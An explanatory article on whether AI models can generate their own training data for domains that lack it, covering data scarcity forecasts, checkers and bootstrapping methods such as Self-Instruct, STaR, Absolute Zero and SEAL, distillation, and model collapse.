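# Can AI systems generate training data for new domains, and how would that ability be tracked over time?

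## What is training data, and when does a domain lack it?

Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, they are mostly text, such as web pages, books, code, questions with answers, and records of attempts at a task. People wrote nearly all of this material at first, but a growing share is synthetic data, which is generated by a model or program rather than recorded from people or the world. Developers have the most reason to want synthetic data in a new domain, a kind of task for which little or no good training data exist when the work starts.

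Whether a model can supply what such a domain lacks depends on what is missing, and each stage of training needs something different.

### What each stage of training consumes

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a token being a fragment of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity that training pushes up as a sum over the tokens x of a text:

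log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₀, x₁, x₂) + …

Each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the sum, while one given a low probability adds a large negative number. The formula has no term for truth, so a model trained this way learns to predict whatever the text contains, including its mistakes. This is the basic problem with poor-quality data, meaning data that exist but are wrong, noisy, thin, badly written or irrelevant.

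Pretraining produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns by prediction, but now from prompts paired with good responses. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives their size as thousands to millions of labelled examples.

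Preference labels are a simpler kind of data, since a single label may record only that one response is better than another, not by how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes several responses to one prompt and people rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model to score well with it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Another language model can do the ranking, which is cheap, but the labels may then reflect that model's biases.

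Reinforcement learning can also work without human judgments of quality. Here the data are training environments, each consisting of a task, the tools to attempt it, and a grader that scores the attempt. In the simplest case, the task is a question with a known answer. The model writes an output, a program compares it with the answer and returns a reward, say 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and training raises the average reward. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and firms that build environments for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Their article gives more complex examples. One is a code repository with a failing test suite, where the grader runs the tests after the model has edited the code. Another is an imitation of a spreadsheet program, where the model must build a table of revenue by region and the grader compares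 the result with a reference solution.

Real pipelines don't always follow this sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, splits the first stage into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to long documents. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning altogether. Some developers also reuse successful attempts from a reinforcement learning environment as worked answers in midtraining or fine-tuning, which makes the environment a source of synthetic data.

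### A language with one grammar book

Kalamang, a language with roughly 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea, has almost no text on the web, but it does have a grammar book. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) examines how well language models can translate Kalamang using only that book. The researchers gave models the whole book, only its example sentences with their English translations, or only the rest. In the sample translations they discuss, the example sentences helped the models produce correct grammar more than the grammatical explanations did.

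Suppose a developer wants a good Kalamang translator and hopes a model can produce the missing sentence pairs. The model that produces the pairs is the generator, and the model that the developer then trains on them and tests is the student. The same model may be both at different times. The grammar book is the seed data, the small or poor starting set that the developer gives the generator.

If a stronger model already translated Kalamang well, the developer could train a student model on its translations, which is called distillation. This can produce an excellent student, but it transfers an existing ability from one model to another, so it is little evidence of whether models can generate training data for a domain that no model has mastered. Without a stronger model, the developer has to bootstrap, which means using a weak model to make better data. For example, the model could translate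 English sentences into Kalamang and back. The developer would keep only the English-Kalamang pairs whose English comes back intact, train on those, and repeat with the improved model.

The round trip is a weak checker (a checker is anything that separates good outputs from bad ones). If the generator confuses the words for "father" and "uncle" in the same way in both directions, the English comes back intact and the error enters the training set. A Kalamang speaker would catch the error at once, but none of the researchers spoke the language, and they say they therefore could not judge the quality of translations into it by reading them. A program can still compare an output with a reference translation, but references exist only for sentences that somebody has already translated, and the point of generating data is to go beyond those. Checking is much easier in programming and formal mathematics,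 where a test suite or a proof checker can grade an answer that no person has seen before.

### How much human text is there?

Kalamang is an extreme case, but the overall supply of text is also limited. Epoch AI's latest estimate, in *AI in 2030* (a September 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind), puts the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030 if trends hold. Training sets for language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year. The computing power used for frontier models has grown faster, fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

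The range comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Its central estimate of the stock was 300 trillion tokens, excluding low-quality text and allowing for models reading the same text more than once. It gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on how developers train their models. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so companies often use more data than the most efficient training would require. The forecast date was 2027 if they used five times the most efficient amount, and 2025 if they used a hundred times.

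These forecasts deserve some caution because an earlier one was wrong. In 2022 the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but two years later they moved the date to about 2028. They did so partly because of evidence that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The 2022 estimate had also relied heavily on books and scientific papers as the source of good text, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such curated collections. That finding alone multiplied the estimated stock of good text by five, without any new writing. This suggests that a shortage depends partly on the methods available for cleaning and selecting data.

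An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, supports the same conclusion. They trained models on different combinations of the public model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text collections, from broader scrapes and better extraction and filtering, cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in the model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by current standards and their tests fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for frontier systems.

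Models can learn from images, video and audio as well as text. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, with these included, the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available for training by 2030. However, new web text can no longer be assumed to be written by people. Linford (2026), in *A third of the new web is now machine-written*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages, in which more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship. Repeated training on such output risks model collapse, in which models lose accuracy and variety over successive generations. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as summarised by The Living Library, concludes that synthetic data have not yet proved a full substitute for real data, particularly in pretraining.

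None of these totals helps much with a particular domain. Another hundred trillion tokens of English would contain hardly any Kalamang.

### Tasks that nobody has written down

Reinforcement learning runs short of problems with checkable answers rather than text, because the model generates the text itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate that in its reasoning training, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

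Reinforcement learning tasks are hard to find on the web, which mostly holds the finished results of work, such as a published report or a corrected program. It seldom records the situation in which the work began, the tools the worker had, or a rule for scoring someone else's attempt, because nobody had a reason to write these down. Mathematics and coding tasks came first largely because their answers are easy to verify. Demand has since spread to office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, for which developers must build the task, the imitation software and the grader, or pay others to do so. The resulting data can be poor because the simulation is broken or the grader rewards the wrong thing. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the imitation websites offered are too buggy to use.

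A task's difficulty must also suit the model. Common reinforcement learning algorithms have the model attempt the same task many times and compare the scores, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt passes. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a batch of 64 contains at least one success about 73 per cent of the time; at 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to 6 per cent, and most of the computing power is wasted.

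The tasks that are useful for training a model change as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. Meanwhile, tasks that were once too hard become useful. Developers therefore need new and harder tasks for as long as they keep training, whereas a collection of text keeps most of its value from one model to the next.

### Four starting points

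The meaning of the claim that AI "can generate training data" for a domain depends on what data the domain already has. A domain may have plenty of data for one stage of training and little for another. For example, law has many documents but very few graded tasks.

Where good data exist, as for translation between English and French, a generator can add quantity and variety, or rewrite documents as questions and answers. The claim that an AI system can generate training data should then mean that a student model trained with the generated data does better than one trained on the existing data alone. This is hard to achieve because the existing data are already good. Distillation, in which the student learns from a teacher model's outputs, is common here, and a good result may come more from the teacher's abilities at the task than from any skill at making data.

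The central case for the rest of this subject is a domain where only poor data exist. The Kalamang material would be such a case if it consisted of a few thousand scraped sentence pairs, many of them mistranslated and others matched with the wrong sentence. Generating training data would then mean turning these pairs into a set that trains a better student than the raw pairs do. A fair test would also include a student trained on the same pairs after ordinary filtering, since otherwise the generator might get credit for merely removing the worst ones. It is hard to determine where any improvement comes from. The generator may correct errors using knowledge it picked up elsewhere, such as knowledge of related languages, or it may write fluent sentences that preserve the errors and make them harder to spot.

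Other domains have almost no data, but answers can be checked. For example, no one has written programs in a newly invented programming language, but its compiler and a set of tests can separate working programs from broken ones. A generator must propose varied, solvable tasks and solve some of them often enough for the checker to find correct solutions to keep. The checker then provides the information that existing examples would have provided. This starting point is favourable but may be narrow. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as largely confined to formal settings, with limited carry-over to open-ended reasoning.

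Finally, a domain may have neither data nor a checker. If the Kalamang grammar book were lost and no speaker could be found, a model could still generate sentences that looked like Kalamang, but nobody could tell whether they were training data or noise. Testing the student would be as hard as filtering the generator's output, since both require an independent way to recognise a right answer. Generating data in such a domain therefore has to include making a checker, perhaps by using another model as a judge or by waiting for real-world outcomes to show which answers were right. Sometimes a developer can pay for a checker, such as a Kalamang speaker if one can be found. A speaker would work slowly, so the developer would have to choose a few of the generator's sentences for them to check.

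## How can a model make data better than the data it learned from?

A generator can write only what it has learned or can work out, so a student trained on its output may seem unable to learn more than the generator knew. If the word for "canoe" appears nowhere in a collection of Kalamang sentences, rewriting the collection a thousand times won't reveal it.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put this objection in mathematical form. Let X be the truth about a task, Z₁ a model, and Z₂ a second model that a developer trains on data written by Z₁. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures, in bits, how much a model's state reveals about the truth. If the data depend on nothing except Z₁ and chance, a basic theorem called the data processing inequality gives

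I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

At best, the second model knows as much about the task as the first. It usually knows less, because a finite sample misses rare cases. Repeating the loop leads towards model collapse. Li, Sun and Deng saw something similar when they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them.

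However, the theorem only covers closed loops. If some outside signal S also influences the training, the limit becomes

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁)

The last term is the information S adds about the task beyond what the first model already contained. A useful signal therefore makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### What a loop can add

The most common outside signal is a checker. Random sampling adds no information about the task, but it produces varied candidates for the checker to filter.

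A model can also draw on documents written by people. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took human-written web pages and had a model write an instruction that each page would answer. The model then picked out the best pairs for training. Only the instructions were synthetic, so the answers contained knowledge from the people who wrote the pages.

A generator can also get new information by running a program or playing a game. When a model writes a short program and runs it, the output may not appear in any existing text. Similarly, when it plays a game, the rules determine who won.

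Gains from extra computation are harder to reconcile with the theorem. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, became superhuman at chess using only the rules and a lot of computing power. The rules already determine which moves are best, so by the usual mathematical definitions AlphaZero gained almost no information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that these definitions are misleading because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A real learner has limited computing power, so learning from the rules of chess is very different from learning from a million excellent games.

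Researchers tested this idea with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Language models had to predict a row's state after 48 steps from its starting state. Under one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. A third rule produced a mixture of randomness and structure, and the models kept improving as training went on. All three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can therefore create material worth learning from, but the same amount of it can also produce trivia or noise.

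A model can produce training data that is better than its usual output. It may solve a problem only once in a hundred attempts, or only after a very long chain of reasoning. Training on the successful attempt can teach the model to find the solution more directly, provided there is a way to identify which attempt succeeded.

### How much is a checker worth?

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right. A checker passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so it keeps 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones. About 69 per cent of the kept answers are right, compared with 20 per cent before checking.

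In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, t the rate at which the checker passes right answers, and f the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A fraction pt of all answers is right and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and passes, so

share of kept answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If f rises to 0.3 in the example, the share falls to 43 per cent. If f equals t, the formula reduces to p, so the checker discards data without raising the share.

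The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Checking multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the checker multiplies them by 9, giving 9 to 4. So a strict checker can be better than a lenient one even if it rejects many right answers. A checker that passes only half the right answers but just 2 per cent of the wrong ones has a ratio of 25 and would produce a set that is 86 per cent right. The set would be smaller, but that matters little when it is easy to generate more answers.

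Difficult domains need much better checkers. If only 1 per cent of the answers are right, the original checker produces a set that is about 8 per cent right. Checking twice would help if the two checks made independent mistakes, since the ratios would multiply. But running the Kalamang round trip twice with the same model would not catch a word the model always confuses.

Bootstrapping therefore depends on something in the loop recognising right answers more reliably than the generator produces them. Checking is far more reliable than generating in formal mathematics, where a model may need thousands of attempts to find a proof that a proof checker can verify mechanically. The advantage is less certain when a model checks its own work. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Adapting Language Models* that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, but that methods relying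 on a model's own judgments are limited by its current ability to evaluate. Li, Sun and Deng conclude that the capacity to verify is the bottleneck for synthetic data, and that extending it may matter more than adding data or computing power.

### Self-Instruct and STaR

The two best-known early methods, both from 2022, differ mainly in what they check. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to follow instructions without collecting thousands of human examples. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six human-written and two it had generated earlier, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks. A program discarded tasks that were obviously malformed or too similar to existing ones, and added the rest to the pool of examples.

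The process produced 52,445 instructions. After GPT-3 was trained on them, its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measures overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human labels, scored 40.8.

This result is surprising because nothing in the loop checked whether the answers were correct. One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and found that only 58 per cent had an acceptable answer and 54 per cent were valid in every respect. The likely explanation is that GPT-3's main problem was that it hadn't been trained to respond to instructions, rather than that it lacked the necessary information. Before training, it tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and to continue when it should have stopped. Flawed examples could still teach it the form of a response.

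The poor answers limited the result. Human ratings almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions, but when a stronger version of InstructGPT rewrote the answers, the trained model improved by a further 10 per cent. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how Alpaca, an instruction-following model from the same year, likewise took its questions from the Self-Instruct method and its answers from a stronger OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues suspected that their gains would be concentrated in tasks common in the pretraining text, which would make the method least useful in a new domain.

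STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", does check answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with questions and correct answers but almost no examples of the reasoning in between. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, guided by about ten worked examples.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
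3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers reveal the correct answer and have the model write reasoning that leads to it.
4. They train the original model on all the kept reasoning, without the hints, and repeat the process with the resulting model.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), improved from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning. Training it on the correct answers without reasoning gave 60.0 per cent. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 3.1 to only 10.7 per cent.

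The third step keeps the loop from stalling, since a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set. The model also needs some initial ability for the first round to work. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on addition.

STaR checks only the final answer, so it is a weak check on the reasoning. The everyday reasoning test has five choices per question, so bad reasoning reaches the right answer about 20 per cent of the time by luck. Even if all sound reasoning passes, t/f is then at most 5, and on yes-or-no questions it is at most 2. In addition problems, a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often damages a model's calibration,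 meaning the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

### Self-play, with one model setting and solving the tasks

STaR still needs people to supply questions and answers. Self-play removes that need by having a model generate its own challenges. The idea goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models by having a single model both propose and solve programming tasks.

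Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model, acting as proposer, sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails or gives different outputs on two runs, and otherwise records the output. The model then acts as solver, and may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python checks the solution, so wrong answers rarely pass.

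The proposer also needs a reason to write useful tasks. Zhao and colleagues had the solver attempt each task several times and calculated its success rate s. They then set the proposer's reward to

- 0 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − s otherwise

The proposer gets a reward of 0 for a task that the solver always or never completes, and 0.875 for a task that the solver completes in one attempt out of eight. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver can only just manage, and the tasks should get harder as the solver improves. But the reward measures only difficulty, and neither it nor Python can show whether a task teaches anything useful outside the loop.

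In this case the training did carry over. The researchers began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family that already specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though every training task was about code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

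The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training, since the starting model had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues report beating the best earlier model of this size by 1.8 points, but that model started from the general version of Qwen, while theirs started from the coding version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, it scored about 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the earlier model, which used 57,000 curated problems, and 46.3 for another that used 8,500. Starting from the coding version, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, while three models trained on curated data scored between 41.5 and 44.3. Self-made tasks beat human-made ones in four of these five comparisons between models with the same starting point.

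Later systems mostly differ in what they use in place of Python. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several of them. SPICE generates questions and reference answers from documents, and R-Few relies on some labelled examples. Agent0 gives the solver tools and treats its most common answer as the correct one. This can work well even when most attempts are wrong. If a model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time and its errors are scattered, the most common answer will usually be correct. But if 60 per cent of its attempts share the same misconception, that misconception is labelled as correct and training reinforces it.

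*G-Zero* (2026) uses no outside checking and targets open-ended tasks. One model proposes questions and hints, another learns from the hints, and an internal signal estimates how difficult each question is and how informative its hint is. The paper concludes that models can improve using only this kind of feedback. Such a loop can spread knowledge the model already has or use computation to produce better answers, but it cannot detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

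Cowsik and Dolev didn't use even a pretrained model in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026). They started with two models whose weights were random. One proposes programs for a simple general-purpose computer, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second model's prediction error on natural datasets changed predictably with the amount of computing power used for self-play. This is good evidence that computation alone can teach a model general patterns. The model would still need outside data to learn facts that depend on the world, such as the Kalamang word for "canoe".

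### Rewarding data for the improvement they cause

All the checkers so far assess individual answers or tasks. But developers mainly care whether a set of training data makes the student better, and correct data can still be poor teaching material. Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a method called SEAL that rewards a model directly for writing data that improve it.

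SEAL has one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. SEAL trains a copy of the model on that list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, SEAL compares the results of several lists for the same passage and trains the model to write more lists like the best one.

The researchers tested SEAL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, first after training on one passage at a time and then after training on 200 passages together.

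| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, although the passage contained the information needed. The implications restated that information in a form the model could learn from, which fits Finzi and colleagues' argument that the value of data depends on the learner. After two rounds of SEAL training, the small model wrote slightly better training data for itself than GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, did. Skill at a task is therefore different from skill at writing training data for it.

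In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model chose from a menu of ways to transform the examples and set options for the training. Its success rate was 72.5 per cent, up from 20 per cent before SEAL training. But the researchers had selected the eight puzzles in this test because a 1-billion-parameter model could solve them with the right settings, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

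SEAL takes a lot of computation because each reward requires training and testing a model. One evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five lists each takes two to three hours if run one at a time. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. For a new domain, the bigger obstacle is that every passage in the outer loop needs reference questions with answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest having the model write the questions itself, but this would bring back the problem of self-checking.

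A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that SEAL still only lets a model write training examples and choose training settings, within a fixed template. In principle, a model could write any program to improve itself, including one that collects new data.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether these loops teach a model anything it couldn't do before. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning with a checker usually raises pass@1, but Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original model catches up when both models get many attempts. On this view, training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

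*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 on mathematics problems by 0.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to the hardest problems, on which every attempt fails.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning depends on individual tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the original model write the solutions, replacing its token with the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens in this way recovered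 90.5 per cent of the improvement, and just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. The original model evidently had most of the knowledge it needed. Still, a few tokens can redirect an entire solution, and the altered solutions were nearly twice as long as the original model's. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, so the trained model had learned something about which choices to make.

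Pass@256 may also be a poor measure of ability. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Raising its success rate to 50 per cent would hardly change pass@256, although most people would say the model had learned to solve the problem. Lucky guesses also count as solutions. Answers in the competition that both teams used, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning looks better when the reasoning is graded as well as the answer, and another that found longer, carefully controlled training could extend what a model can solve.

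In STaR's addition experiment, the model trained without hints stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it became good at adding numbers one digit shorter. A training loop that orders tasks so that each prepares the model for the next may therefore let it solve much harder problems than the original model could by repeated guessing.

Search can also produce results that are new to everyone. Li, Sun and Deng describe two systems, SATLUTION and LegoNE, in which language models propose algorithms and outside programs test them or verify their guarantees. SATLUTION's programs for solving logic problems outperformed the human-designed winners of a major competition. LegoNE found game theory algorithms with better proven guarantees than any previously known human design. Neither system changed the model's parameters, but a developer could train a model on such discoveries.

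Greater reliability is valuable for generating data even if it isn't a new ability. A model that succeeds in half its attempts needs 2 attempts on average for each correct example, while one that succeeds in 1 per cent needs 100. The dispute over whether the ability is new matters more when the model almost never succeeds at first, as may happen in a new domain. The loop then needs easier tasks to build up from, or outside help.

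Cai and colleagues had a stronger teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the student's ability, trained the student on them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. The range of problems the student could solve grew, but only after the teacher supplied solutions that the student had rarely or never found.

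### Distillation and Chinese AI models

Distillation on a much larger scale has become a political issue. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

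Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and the documents show that distillation is widespread but not how much of any model's performance comes from it.

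Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model, but Reuters reports that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

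## What happens when models train repeatedly on data made by models?

Model collapse can happen even to a model with only two adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. The two numbers are the curve's mean and its variance (a measure of spread). The researcher then throws the measurements away, draws 100 new heights from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process.

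Each fit tends to come out slightly too narrow. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. With n samples, the standard fit has an expected variance of (n − 1)/n times that of the curve the samples came from. After g rounds, therefore,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^g × original variance

For n = 100 and g = 100, an average of 37 per cent of the original variance is left. In the median run, only about 13 per cent is left, but a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average.

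Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero in every run, even though its average over all runs is the same at every round. The variance shrinks because random errors multiply from round to round. If one round raises it by half and the next cuts it by half, 75 per cent of the original is left.

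Collapse takes on the order of n rounds, where n is the number of samples, so small datasets are much more vulnerable. With a million samples, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01 per cent of the expected variance. Rare items disappear first. If a model learns only word frequencies and writes a new text as long as the original, a word that appears once in the original has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the new text, and it can never return. The chance of losing that word within ten rounds is about 84 per cent under the formula of Suresh and colleagues, compared with 18 per cent for a word that appears ten times and practically zero for one that appears a hundred times. A few thousand Kalamang sentences would lose much of their vocabulary long before a large English collection did.

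### Language models trained on their own text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They tested language models with OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then used it to generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of that text. They trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

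The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

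The setup was severe because nothing checked the output and the model wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so removes variety from the start. Even then, the later generations predicted real text much better than the model had before any fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that training repeatedly on unchecked model output damages models, but developers seldom train models that way.

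### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep their old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew just as fast but contained only model output, so the larger dataset alone doesn't explain the difference.

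A simpler case, linear regression, helps to explain the difference. Let one round of fitting add one unit of error. If each round replaces the data, the total after g rounds is g units. If the data accumulate, the material added in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error is about 1/i². The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65. For a growing but wholly synthetic dataset, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit but grows very slowly.

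The same holds for the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that if the original samples stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of its true value, however many rounds follow. For n = 100, that minimum is 98 per cent.

Accumulation can keep error bounded, but Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) show in *From Collapse to Improvement* that it cannot by itself make a model better over the rounds, which fits the information limit on closed loops. Adding fresh real data can improve the model, even if the share of real data in each round shrinks, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast and the datasets grow quickly enough. Accumulation also worked less well for images. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, the error on pictures of faces kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details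 such as glasses.

Part of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, identifies eight definitions. Bakshi and Chakraborty apply it to any lasting rise above the first model's error, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for error that keeps getting notably worse. A model whose error rises by half and then levels off has collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

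### A round of synthetic data that helped

A single round of training on model output can be useful even when real data are limited. In *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), researchers trained a model with about 100 million parameters on 100 million words. They used that model to generate about 100 million tokens of text, then trained new models from scratch on a mixture of the original and generated text.

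With ordinary sampling, the new models scored an average of 3.0 per cent higher across seven language tests than models trained on the original text alone. A second method, contrastive decoding, raised this to 4.9 per cent. It uses the finished model together with a much earlier version of the same model, and scores each candidate token by

log P(token | finished model) − log P(token | early version)

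The method selects only from tokens that are reasonably likely under the finished model, and favours those whose probability rose most during training. The generated text therefore exaggerates what the model learned late. The gains were largest on tests of skills such as tracking objects through a story, while ordinary sampling did slightly better on grammar.

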